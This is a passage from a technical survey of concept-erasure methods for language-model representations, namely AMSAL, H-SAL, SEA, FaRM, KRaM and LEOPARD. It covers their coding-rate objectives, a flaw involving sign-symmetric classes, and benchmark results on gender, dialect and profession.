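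AMSAL did better on a set of about 3,000 tweets by users who had reported their age and gender. It reduced the gap in sentiment prediction error between genders from 0.011 to 0.002 and between age groups from 0.031 to 0.026. The average error rose only from 0.745 to 0.754 on a five-point scale.

Results on language models were mixed. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences, and an unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. For gender, AMSAL lowered BERT's rate from 57.25% to 54.20%. For religion, it raised RoBERTa's rate from 60.95% to 73.33%. SAL with the true labels also raised it, to 71.43%, so the lack of labels doesn't explain that failure.

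The balanced tweets show the objective's weakness in real data. The guessed labels matched sentiment 74% to 76% of the time, far more often than they matched dialect, and erasing them left the sentiment classifier at chance. Labels for 20% of the tweets hardly helped, leaving accuracy at 0.57 and the gap at 0.29. AMSAL uses such labels only to choose among the assignments it has already found, so they can't help if all of those follow sentiment.

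Shao and colleagues report that the problem is much milder when the two sentiments aren't equally common, because the group sizes then help to distinguish sentiment from dialect. Their results only weakly support this. With 80% of tweets in one sentiment class, AMSAL lowered the F1 score, averaged equally over both classes, from 0.66 to 0.49, which is close to the 0.444 from always predicting the more common class. SAL with the true labels scored 0.65.

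They recommend comparing the concept labels AMSAL guesses with the task labels before erasing. A close match suggests that erasure will hurt performance on the task. But a poor match doesn't show that AMSAL has found the right concept, since it may have found one that is neither the intended concept nor the task.

### Self-descriptions in place of labels

H-SAL, by Shao and colleagues (2026), replaces the protected attribute with text that people write about themselves. On Stack Exchange, X is the vector of a question title and an answer, and H is the vector of the "About Me" text of the person who wrote the answer. H-SAL runs SAL with the covariance matrix of X and H in place of Σ_XZ. The attribute labels serve only to evaluate the result.

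SAL gets only one useful direction from a two-valued attribute, while H-SAL gets many from the self-descriptions. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Mathematics site, the singular values fall slowly, which Shao and colleagues take to mean that information about users is spread over many directions. Shared subject matter could produce the same pattern. In one of their examples, a user whose profile mentions the programming language C# writes an answer about C#. We can't tell from the singular values which shared directions concern a protected attribute and which concern programming.

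The indirect route works only if the part of X that covaries with the attribute also covaries with the self-description. X can covary with both without meeting this condition. Suppose one coordinate of X reflects gender and another reflects a hobby, and the profiles mention only the hobby, which is unrelated to gender. H-SAL would then remove the hobby coordinate but not the gender coordinate.

A sufficient condition follows from linear regression. Suppose we predict Z from H, and the part of Z that the regression can't explain has no covariance with X. Then

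Σ_XZ = Σ_XH Σ_HH⁻¹ Σ_HZ

Every column of Σ_XZ is now a combination of columns of Σ_XH, so deleting the whole span of Σ_XH would guard Z. That span can be the entire space when H has as many coordinates as X. H-SAL removes only the top directions (50 in the main experiments), so the guarantee no longer applies.

Shao and colleagues derive a different condition. Let ρ₂ be the highest correlation between a linear score of X and one of H, and let ρ₃ be the same for H and Z. If both correlations involve the same direction of H, and the signs agree, then the highest correlation between X and Z is at least

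ρ₂ρ₃ − √((1 − ρ₂²)(1 − ρ₃²))

This bound is positive only if ρ₂² + ρ₃² exceeds 1. At ρ₂ = ρ₃ = 0.9 it is 0.62, but at 0.7 it is negative and gives no information. The benchmark's links between profiles and attributes look fairly weak, since probes on the profiles identified gender, reputation and engagement with 62% to 75% accuracy. The bound also concerns only whether X and Z are correlated, and doesn't limit how much of that correlation remains after the edit.

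The experiments covered five attributes on four sites. These are some of the results for Llama and Mistral, in percent:

| Model, site and attribute | TPR gap before | TPR gap, SAL | TPR gap, H-SAL | Accuracy before | Accuracy, SAL | Accuracy, H-SAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, Stack Overflow, country | 12.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 67.9 | 67.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama, Stack Overflow, reputation | 9.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
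| Llama, English, country | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Mistral, Super User, reputation | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| Mistral, English, engagement | 8.6 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 62.4 | 59.7 | 59.6 |

In averages over BERT, Llama and Mistral, H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of site and attribute, and an equal gap in two. It did this without using the attribute, and with a single edit for all five attributes. But H-SAL removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only about as many as the attribute has groups, and H-SAL had lower task accuracy in all 20 combinations. When H-SAL removed only five directions, it left the smaller gap in just seven combinations. The self-descriptions therefore seem to be a less precise guide than the labels, and H-SAL makes up for this by removing more directions.

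### Good and bad answers in place of labels

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, used the same decomposition to change how a language model behaves while it runs. Their method, SEA, needs prompts that each come with a good answer and a bad one, such as a truthful answer and a fabricated one. It has four steps:

1. Record three vectors per prompt inside the model: one for the prompt alone, one for the prompt with the good answer, and one for the prompt with the bad answer.
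2. Compute the covariance of the prompt vectors with the good-answer vectors, and separately with the bad-answer vectors. Decompose both matrices.
3. Build one projection that keeps the top directions from the good answers, and another that deletes the top directions from the bad answers.
4. As the model runs, apply both projections to its vectors in the later layers, add the two results, and rescale each coordinate to its original overall size.

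Because of the addition in step 4, SEA doesn't erase a concept in the sense of linear guardedness. If the good-answer projection keeps a direction that the other deletes, the sum still contains that direction. Before rescaling, it has half the weight of a direction that both projections keep.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, SEA raised the share of questions on which Llama 2 7B Chat preferred the best answer from 36.96% to 39.41%, or about 20 more questions. The projections came from a different dataset, and 25 examples were enough for some improvement. Swapping the roles of good and bad answers lowered the score to 35.13%, so the directions carry information about truthfulness. Using only the projection that deletes bad-answer directions, the step most like erasure, also lowered the score, to 34.88%.

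The version that scored 39.41% edited 21 layers and took 21% longer to run. The paper's introduction reports a 3.67% increase in running time alongside that score, but that increase comes from a version that edited four layers and scored 38.31%. The gains on five other models were smaller, between 0.1 and 0.8 points.

SEA had less effect on social bias. On BBQ, a test of whether stereotypes influence a model's answers, accuracy rose only from 43.02% to 43.80%. A nonlinear version, which transforms each coordinate before the decomposition, reached 56.17% but lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, from 22.83% to 14.90%.

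### What these edits remove

A spectral eraser reduces the covariance between X and the variable used to build its matrix. For AMSAL, that variable is a set of guessed groups, and for H-SAL, it is the vector of a self-description. Calling the result "gender erasure" assumes that the variable closely tracks gender, which can only be tested with gender labels.

The H-SAL experiments suggest that H-SAL often makes a helpfulness classifier treat groups more equally. They used labels to measure TPR gaps but did not train new probes to predict the attributes after the edit, so it is unknown whether the attributes can still be predicted from the vectors. In the biographies, a smaller gap was a poor guide to whether they could.

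Task labels can't replace concept labels either. Simai and Ravfogel train their nonlinear eraser without task labels, and prove that no classifier can get any information about the concept from its output if two assumptions hold. The eraser must allow perfect reconstruction of the original vectors, and its output must be independent of the concept in the whole population. Checking that independence in practice again requires concept-labeled examples.

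A basic test needs only about 1,000 labelled test examples, which give a margin of error of about three percentage points on a probe's accuracy. With a few thousand more, the indirect methods may be unnecessary. On balanced tweets, AMSAL reduced sentiment accuracy to 0.57 even though it had dialect labels for about 6,000 of 30,000 examples. In the earlier experiment, SAL was fitted directly to 5,000 labelled tweets, and it kept sentiment accuracy at 0.76 and left a smaller gap.

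## How does a coding rate serve to erase a concept?

Most of the erasers described so far are linear maps, and a nonlinear probe can often still recover the concept from their output. FaRM (Fairness-aware Rate Maximization) and KRaM (Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximizer) instead use a neural network as the eraser. The network is nonlinear, so there is no projection matrix and no removed subspace. Both methods train it to maximise a quantity built from coding rates, which estimate the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors.

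### The coding rate

Suppose we want to store N vectors with D coordinates each, and we can tolerate an average squared error of ε² per vector. Let the vectors be the rows of a matrix F. The coding rate, in bits per vector, is

R(F) = ½ log₂ det(I + (D/ε²)M), with M = FᵀF/N

M is the second-moment matrix, whose (i, j) entry is the average product of coordinates i and j. Its eigenvalues λᵢ are the mean squares of the vectors along D perpendicular directions. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the rate is the sum of ½ log₂(1 + Dλᵢ/ε²) over all directions. A direction adds almost nothing to the rate if the vectors extend along it by much less than the permitted error.

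Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006), in *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, explain the formula by packing spheres:

1. Spread the permitted error evenly, so that each coordinate has an error variance of ε²/D.
2. The vectors with this error added fill a region whose volume is proportional to √det(M + (ε²/D)I). The error alone fills a sphere whose volume is proportional to √det((ε²/D)I).
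3. The ratio of the two volumes is roughly the number of spheres that fit into the region.
4. To store a vector, we only need to record which sphere it is in. This takes log₂ of the number of spheres, which equals R(F).

Take D = 2 and ε² = 0.5, so that D/ε² = 4, and compare two pairs of unit vectors:

| Vectors | Eigenvalues of M | det(I + 4M) | Rate in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tight: (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) | 0.92 and 0.08 | 6.16 | 1.31 |
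| Spread: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 9.00 | 1.58 |

The spread pair takes more bits to store. But the formula measures spread around the origin, not around the average of the vectors, so two identical vectors at (1, 0) would still have a rate of 1.16 bits.

The *class-wise rate* is the average cost when each class has its own code:

R_c(F) = Σⱼ πⱼ · ½ log₂ det(I + (D/ε²)Mⱼ)

Here πⱼ is the share of vectors in class j, and Mⱼ is the second-moment matrix of that class. M is the average of the Mⱼ weighted by class size, and the logarithm of a determinant is concave, so R_c can't exceed R.

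### From separating classes to mixing them

Ma and colleagues used coding rates to sort unlabelled data into groups. Their algorithm starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union saves the most bits, until no merger saves any. In *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020) used coding rates to train classifiers. They trained a network to maximise R − R_c, which spreads out the data as a whole while compressing each class. They proved that, given enough dimensions and a small enough ε, the best arrangement puts the classes in mutually perpendicular subspaces.

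Knowing the class saves R − R_c bits per vector. Yu and colleagues compare this saving to information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. An eraser should reduce the saving to zero, so that knowing someone's gender doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to store their vector.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states the general goal in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The edited vectors should share almost no mutual information with the concept and as much as possible with the original vectors. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of coordinates, whereas a coding rate can be computed from just a determinant. However, the coding rate formula treats each class as if it were normally distributed around the origin.

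### FaRM without a task

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced FaRM in two forms. The first preserves no particular task and maximises the sum

R_c(F) + R(F)

The training works as follows:

1. Pass the original vectors through the network. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used four layers for GloVe and the biographies and seven for tweets.
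2. Rescale the outputs to a common length with layer normalisation. Without this step, the network could raise both rates just by making the vectors longer.
3. Group the outputs by their concept labels and compute the two rates.
4. Adjust the network's weights by a gradient step that raises the sum.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of passes through the data. The finished network can then edit new vectors without knowing their labels.

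If all the vectors have length 1, this sum is highest when each class, taken by itself, extends equally in all directions. With vectors of that length, the eigenvalues of M add up to 1, and by the formula R is highest when they are all equal. The same holds for every Mⱼ.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi describe the first term as making the members of a class uncorrelated. The second term, R, measures how spread out the outputs are, not how they relate to the inputs, so random vectors pointing in all directions would score just as well. The paper describes this term as preserving information, which overstates its effect. Some information about the inputs survives because the network computes its output from them, but the objective doesn't directly reward keeping it.

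### FaRM with a task

The second form preserves a chosen task and maximises

−(task loss) + λ(R_c(F) − R(F))

The overall rate R now has the opposite sign, so training pushes it down. Raising R_c spreads each class out while lowering R keeps the whole set from expanding, so the classes are forced to overlap. The term in brackets is never positive and reaches zero when all the classes have the same second-moment matrix.

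In this form the network is BERT itself, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi trained together with a two-layer task classifier. They set λ to 0.01, and performance changed little for values between 0.0001 and 1. When λ was 10, the model failed to learn the task, and when it was 0.00001 or below, the concept became easier to recover.

Without the task loss, this form fails because the network can reach the maximum by mapping every input to the same point, which makes all the second-moment matrices equal and R_c − R zero. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tried it on GloVe and got a gender accuracy of 49.8%, which looks like perfect erasure, but the rank of the matrix of edited vectors had dropped from 300 to 2, so nearly all the other information had been lost too. The first form avoids this collapse because it rewards a high overall rate.

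FaRM can also erase several attributes at once. One version computes a separate rate term for each attribute and adds them up. The other uses partial membership, so when the attributes are gender and age, a young woman counts half towards "female" and half towards "young".

### KRaM: similarity in place of classes

The class-wise rate requires classes, but some concepts don't have them. For example, the share of a town's residents who are African American is a continuous number. A concept can also be a vector, as when an online comment has a separate score for how much it concerns each of several religions. Sorting such values into bins would create classes but discard information.

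Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, replaced the classes with an N × N matrix G, called a kernel matrix. The entry Gᵢⱼ is 1 if examples i and j have the same concept value and falls towards 0 as their values move apart. The kernel rate is

R(F|G) = ½ log₂ det(I + (D/(Nε²)) FFᵀ ⊙ G)

FFᵀ contains the inner products between all pairs of edited vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. If every entry of G is 1, the formula reduces to R(F).

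Two unit vectors are enough to see how it works. Let their inner product be c and their concept similarity g, and write a for D/(Nε²). The determinant is

(1 + a)² − (acg)²

If the two examples have the same concept value, g is 1 and the determinant is largest when c = 0, so training pushes their vectors towards a right angle. If their values are very different, g is close to 0 and the angle hardly affects the determinant. KRaM therefore pulls apart examples with similar concept values and lets examples with very different values end up close together.

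The full objective is to maximise

R(F|G) − λ|R(F) − b|

where b is the coding rate of the original vectors. The penalty keeps the overall rate near its starting value, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give two reasons for it. If training maximises the kernel rate alone, the whole set expands and the groups can remain separable by a curved boundary. If training also minimises R(F), the vectors collapse as in FaRM's second form. They first tried to enforce R(F) = b exactly, but this got in the way of raising the kernel rate, so they settled for a penalty.

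The training has these steps:

1. Compute b from the original vectors, which stay fixed throughout.
2. Build G from the concept values. For categories, the entries are 1 for the same class and 0 otherwise. For numbers and vectors, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, whose width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Pass the vectors through a neural network and apply layer normalisation.
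4. Compute R(F|G) and R(F), and adjust the network to raise the objective.
5. Repeat, and choose λ and σ by how well the results hold up on development data.

G grows quickly with the amount of data. The training set for religion has about 72,000 comments, so the full matrix would have over five billion entries. In practice, a computer has to work on smaller batches.

### How the two rates differ for categories

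With two or more classes and a kernel of ones and zeros, the kernel rate becomes

R(F|G) = Σⱼ ½ log₂ det(I + (D/ε²)πⱼMⱼ)

This resembles R_c, but the class share πⱼ is now inside the determinant. The change moves the rate to the other side of R. A lemma by Yu and colleagues contains both bounds:

R_c(F) ≤ R(F) ≤ R(F|G)

The left inequality becomes an equality when all the classes have the same second-moment matrix, and the right one does when the classes lie in perpendicular subspaces. So as the classes become more alike, FaRM's rate rises towards R, while KRaM's rises further above it. If the classes are equally large and M is fixed, both rates are highest when the Mⱼ are equal. If the classes differ in size, the Mⱼ that maximise KRaM's rate can differ somewhat from one another.

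Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove the right-hand bound for kernels in general, but one step of their proof is invalid. They infer an inequality between products of the form (1 + aλᵢ) from the same inequality between products of the λᵢ. The bound is still true, because the determinant inequality they cite also applies directly to the matrix I + aFFᵀ. They also state that the two rates are equal only if every entry of G is 1, but they are equal too when the classes are perpendicular.

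### Why a perfect score doesn't guarantee erasure

Linear guardedness requires every class to have the same average vector. The rates depend on second moments, and classes with equal second moments can have different averages. The papers on FaRM and KRaM don't discuss this problem, but it follows from their formulas.

Replacing a vector v by −v leaves vvᵀ unchanged, and Mⱼ is the average of vvᵀ over class j. If women's vectors evenly fill the upper half of a sphere in three dimensions and men's the lower half, every vector in one class has its opposite in the other, so the two second-moment matrices are equal. Both are I/3, which makes R_c and R as large as they can be for unit vectors. FaRM's first form therefore gives this arrangement the highest possible score, and the rate term in its second form is zero, also the maximum. But the class averages are (0, 0, ½) and (0, 0, −½), and a linear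 probe can identify gender every time from the sign of the third coordinate.

The same argument applies to KRaM with any kernel. If we multiply each edited vector by a sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, entry (i, j) of FFᵀ ⊙ G is multiplied by sᵢsⱼ. This changes neither the determinant nor R(F), so the score stays the same. As long as no first coordinate is zero, we can choose the signs so that the first coordinate is positive for all women and negative for all men. A linear probe can then always predict gender correctly. A flexible enough network could learn to make these sign changes whenever the original vectors reveal gender, as they do on GloVe.

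The next table compares six arrangements of unit vectors in two dimensions, with ε² = 0.5 and equal numbers of women and men. Within each group, the listed points are equally common. The linear probe has a convex loss.

| Women | Men | R | R_c | R(F\|G) | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.58 | Always right | Always right |
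| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.00 | Learns nothing | Learns nothing |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.58 | Learns nothing | Learns nothing |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.00 | Always right | Always right |
| (±1, 0) | (0, ±1) | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.58 | Learns nothing | Always right |
| (±1, 0), (0, ±1) | (±0.71, ±0.71) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.00 | Learns nothing | Always right |

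The second arrangement is genuine erasure, and the third is the collapse that ruins FaRM's second form. The second and fourth have the same three rates, even though gender is fully readable in the fourth.

In the fifth arrangement, both groups average (0, 0), so SAL and LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged, but the low class-wise rate reveals the difference between the groups. Coding rates can also miss nonlinear information, as in the sixth arrangement, where the groups never occupy the same point but have the same averages and second moments.

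### Would centring help?

Yu and colleagues note that if the classes have mean zero, their condition for equality means that the classes have equal covariances. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi likewise introduce the coding rate for normal distributions with mean zero. But neither the FaRM paper nor the KRaM paper describes a step that gives each class a mean of zero.

Layer normalisation doesn't do this, because in its standard form it subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates, not the average vector of a class. If v satisfies the normalisation, so does −v, so the example with the two halves of a sphere still works for normalised vectors. FaRM's printed algorithm also applies the normalisation only during training and returns the network's unnormalised output. The objective doesn't limit what the lengths of those output vectors might reveal.

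Subtracting the average of the whole dataset could even make matters worse. The second-moment matrix of a class is

Mⱼ = Σⱼ + μⱼμⱼᵀ

where Σⱼ is the covariance matrix of the class and μⱼ its average. If two classes have the same covariance matrix, their second moments match only when μ₁ = μ₂ or μ₁ = −μ₂. With equally large classes, centring the whole dataset makes the averages exact opposites, which is the case the rates can't detect.

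Subtracting each class's own average when computing R_c, and the overall average when computing R, would work. The two rates would then be equal only if the classes had both the same average and the same covariance matrix. In the fourth arrangement, R would stay at 1.58 bits but R_c would fall to 0.79, exposing the difference. Ma and colleagues had already given a formula for data whose average isn't zero. It computes the rate from centred vectors and adds the bits needed to store the average once, which become negligible per vector for large groups.

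*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that FaRM and KRaM do well against linear and nonlinear probes in practice, despite this weakness. If the covariances are equal, a difference between the averages goes undetected only if they are exact opposites, and training may rarely end there. But a high score can't replace a test with a new probe. Anyone who needs a linear guarantee can apply LEACE to the network's output.

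### The rate as an opponent's score

*Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2023), a follow-up to FaRM, uses coding rates in a game like the one behind R-LACE. The goal is to keep a model fair while it learns new tasks one after another. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to transform the edited vectors to make R − R_c for the concept as large as possible. The first network is trained to keep that difference small while making R − R_c for the task large.

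The discriminator can expose differences that the rates miss when computed directly on the edited vectors. In the fourth arrangement, it could compute two new coordinates, max(0, v₁ + v₂) and max(0, −v₁ − v₂). These send all women to (1, 0) and all men to (0, 1), which is the first arrangement in the table, and R_c drops from 1.58 to 1.16. A single neural network layer can do this. But training may not find such a transformation, and the first network may only have learned to defeat the particular discriminator it was trained with, as happened when Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT against an adversary.

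## Do rate-distortion methods remove more, and at what cost?

After linear erasure, a nonlinear classifier can still identify gender almost perfectly. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted gender with over 99% accuracy using a kernel classifier, which is linear in nonlinear functions of the coordinates. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used a small neural network as the probe and measured 95.5% accuracy on GloVe after R-LACE. SAL has the same weakness, even when it deletes 30 directions. FaRM and KRaM reduce a neural probe's accuracy on gender to near the guessing rate, but on the biographies they also remove more than half of the vectors' advantage over guessing at predicting a profession.

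### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors, x and x′, as the dot product of two longer feature vectors, Φ(x) and Φ(x′). For a polynomial kernel of degree 2, the features include products such as x₁x₂. The kernel versions of R-LACE and SAL delete directions from Φ(x) instead of from x.

In the earlier example with four quadrants, both groups average zero on x₁ and x₂, but the feature x₁x₂ is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. Once we delete that feature, a linear probe can learn nothing about gender from the remaining features. A nonlinear probe can still recover gender by multiplying x₁ and x₂.

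Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) generalize this objection in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Linear erasure in a feature space defeats only classifiers that are linear in that space, unless the features are roughly normally distributed.

Ravfogel and colleagues approximated Φ with a limited number of features and ran R-LACE on those, because computing their kernel game directly takes time proportional to N⁴. They then trained a neural network to turn each original vector into one whose features match the projected ones. A classifier with the same kernel failed to recover gender from the edited vectors, but classifiers with other kernels could recover it.

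### FaRM and KRaM against earlier erasers

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods on GloVe and on tweets with equal numbers of both dialects and both sentiments. None of the erasers used sentiment labels. The probe was a small neural network, and accuracies are in percent:

| Eraser | GloVe, gender accuracy | GloVe, neighbour overlap | Tweets, dialect accuracy | Tweets, sentiment accuracy |
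| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0 | 1.00 | 87.7 | 75.5 |
| INLP | 86.3 | 0.85 | 69.5 | 75.1 |
| R-LACE | 95.5 | 0.93 | 82.1 | 75.5 |
| Kernel R-LACE | 63.5 | 0.62 | 80.1 | 75.0 |
| FaRM | 53.9 | 0.65 | 54.2 | 74.8 |
| KRaM | 52.6 | 0.65 | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| KRaM with a linear map | 67.0 | 0.73 | 67.5 | 75.4 |

Neighbour overlap is the share of the half of the dataset nearest to each vector before erasure that is still in the nearest half afterwards. Random vectors score 0.5, so FaRM and KRaM's score of 0.65 means that they preserved less than a third of the structure this measure can detect. Kernel R-LACE lost slightly more of that structure and erased less of the concept.

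Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues list the rank of the GloVe vectors after R-LACE as 300, although a true projection would have lowered it, so they may have applied the relaxed matrix without rounding it. The lack of rounding can't explain the high gender accuracy, however, because LEACE needs no rounding and gender accuracy after LEACE was still 96.3% in a later test.

On GloVe, the description length of gender rose from 0.1 kilobits to 8.6 with INLP and 24.6 with FaRM, according to Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi. FaRM also made the word vectors less useful. It lowered their SimLex-999 correlation from 0.374 to 0.242, whereas a single linear projection hardly changes it. The F1 score of a part-of-speech tagger built on the vectors fell only from 95.2% to 93.0%, but accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 80.9% to 74.6%.

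The biographies show a much higher cost:

| Vectors and eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, none | 99.6 | 80.9 | 0.171 |
| BERT, INLP | 94.9 | 77.8 | 0.096 |
| BERT, FaRM | 55.6 | 55.8 | 0.079 |
| FastText, none | 98.9 | 79.9 | 0.185 |
| FastText, INLP | 67.4 | 76.3 | 0.089 |
| FastText, FaRM | 57.6 | 54.8 | 0.006 |

With BERT, FaRM reduced the TPR gap only slightly more than INLP did, and its profession accuracy was 22 points lower. With FastText, FaRM almost closed the gap, but its profession classifier was again wrong nearly half the time.

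FaRM also didn't always reduce the probe's accuracy to near chance. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi skewed the tweets so that 60% or 70% of the happy ones were in African American English, a probe still identified the dialect with about 70% accuracy. When the share was 80%, dialect accuracy fell to 52.1% and sentiment accuracy fell from 71.9% to 63.5%, about one point below INLP.

KRaM can also erase continuous concepts, such as the share of a community's residents who are African American. In a dataset of crime rates, it raised a probe's mean squared error in predicting this share from 0.030 to 0.104. FaRM, applied with the shares sorted into bins, raised it to 0.064. The error was 0.251 with random vectors, so some information remained after KRaM. KRaM also raised the error in predicting the crime rate from 0.046 to 0.069. When it erased religion from vectors of online comments,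 accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

KRaM was less thorough on photographs of faces, where a probe could still detect makeup with 69.6% accuracy, down from 85.7%. In another image test, the background colour of handwritten digits matched the digit in most training images but not in the test images. Erasing colour raised digit-recognition accuracy from 79.9% to 87.1%.

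KRaM preserved more information than methods that directly optimise an estimate of mutual information. One of these methods lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from GloVe vectors to 50.2%, but its vectors correlated at only 0.10 with human ratings on the WordSim-353 word-similarity test. The correlation was 0.48 for KRaM's vectors and 0.70 for the original ones.

### When the task is known in advance

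FaRM's second form trains BERT to do a task while hiding the concept. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi compared it with AdS, which trains BERT against an adversary. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The concept score is measured above a majority guess. "Mention" is the task of detecting whether a tweet mentions another user.

| Task and concept | Task, AdS | Task, FaRM | Concept, ordinary training | Concept, AdS | Concept, FaRM |
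| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment and dialect | 72.9 | 73.2 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Mention and dialect | 81.1 | 78.8 | 28.7 | 21.7 | 0.3 |
| Mention and gender | 89.7 | 88.7 | 15.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Mention and age | 89.2 | 88.6 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Profession and gender | 99.9 | 99.9 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 7.4 |

FaRM hid the concept almost completely in the tweets, with task scores at most 2.3 points below those of AdS. Description lengths support this result for dialect, where FaRM's were longer than those of AdS (324.8 kilobits versus 270.3 on the mention task), but FaRM's were slightly shorter for gender and age.

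On the biographies, FaRM left more gender information than AdS by F1 score, although its description length was longer. These results are hard to interpret because a profession score of 99.9% is far above the 85% accuracy that fine-tuned BERT reached in the R-LACE experiments. The score may be this high because the texts still contained the opening sentence that names the job.

FaRM did better than AdS at erasing two attributes together. When AdS erased both age and gender from tweets, probes scored about two points above guessing on each attribute but 9.1 points above it on their combinations, such as older women. After FaRM, probes scored at most 0.7 points above guessing on the combinations.

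### Linear and nonlinear erasers under one protocol

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reimplemented FaRM and KRaM and ran them alongside LEACE and a new method, LEOPARD. The erasers had no task labels, and the probes were neural networks:

| Eraser | GloVe, gender | GloVe, neighbour overlap | Biographies, gender | Biographies, profession | Tweets, dialect | Tweets, sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
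| None | 100.0 | 1.00 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| LEACE | 96.3 | 0.94 | 98.6 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 0.67 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 0.62 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| LEOPARD, two-stage | 51.8 | 0.76 | 55.9 | 65.5 | 57.2 | 70.2 |

LEACE stops linear probes, but a neural network still recovers gender almost every time, whereas FaRM and KRaM do well against both.

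Nonlinear erasure lowers task accuracy much more on the biographies than on the tweets. FaRM and KRaM lose two points of sentiment accuracy on the tweets, but 24 and 29 points of profession accuracy on the biographies. The tweets are an easy case because sentiment and dialect are unrelated in this sample and the vectors come from an encoder already trained to recognise sentiment. The biographies are harder because profession is associated with gender and the vectors come from a BERT model that wasn't trained to predict profession.

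LEOPARD is an orthogonal projection, P = UUᵀ, where U has one column for each of the r dimensions to keep. It is trained to give all classes the same distribution after the projection, not just the same average. The training objective measures the difference by mapping the projected vectors into a Gaussian kernel's feature space and computing the distance between the class averages there, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. A penalty keeps the columns of U close to perpendicular, and a final rounding step produces a true projection, as in R-LACE.

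Users can adjust r to trade erasure against preservation. The two-stage version first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE and then trains LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions. On the biographies, its results are:

| Dimensions kept, of 768 | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 750 | 97.1 | 79.1 |
| 500 | 79.7 | 75.5 |
| 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

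Without the LEACE stage, gender accuracy at 150 dimensions is 82.1%. Running LEACE first also preserves the linear guarantee, because equal class averages stay equal under any further linear map. The guarantee is lost when LEACE is followed by FaRM or KRaM, because a nonlinear network can make the averages differ again. In the experiments, adding LEACE before these methods erased little more, and on the tweets it lowered sentiment accuracy by another seven or eight points.

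The paper's description lengths are a poor guide to how much gender information remains in the biographies. FaRM does best by this measure, at 236.9 kilobits, compared with 211.8 for KRaM and 192.2 for LEOPARD. But these lengths cover 100,000 two-valued labels, which a sender could transmit in 100 kilobits without using the vectors. A code longer than that means that the probe made confident mistakes, each of which added several bits. On the tweets, LEACE has a length of 190 kilobits, more than the roughly 160 needed without the vectors, even though a probe identifies the dialect 84.5% of the time.

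### How much information has to be lost?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, from the team behind KRaM, gives an upper bound on what an eraser can keep. Let H(X | Z) be the entropy of X given Z, the average number of bits needed to identify a vector once we know its concept value. If the edited vector r(X) carries no information about Z, then

I(r(X); X) ≤ H(X | Z)

where I is mutual information. The proof is short. The eraser has access only to X, so what r(X) reveals about X splits into two parts:

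I(r(X); X) = I(r(X); Z) + I(r(X); X | Z)

After perfect erasure, the output contains no information about the concept Z, so it can keep at most H(X | Z), the entropy of the original vectors X given Z. Perfect erasure therefore loses at least I(X; Z), the information that X contains about the concept. For a two-valued concept, this minimum loss is at most one bit per vector. An eraser that keeps more than H(X | Z) reveals at least one bit about the concept for every extra bit it keeps.

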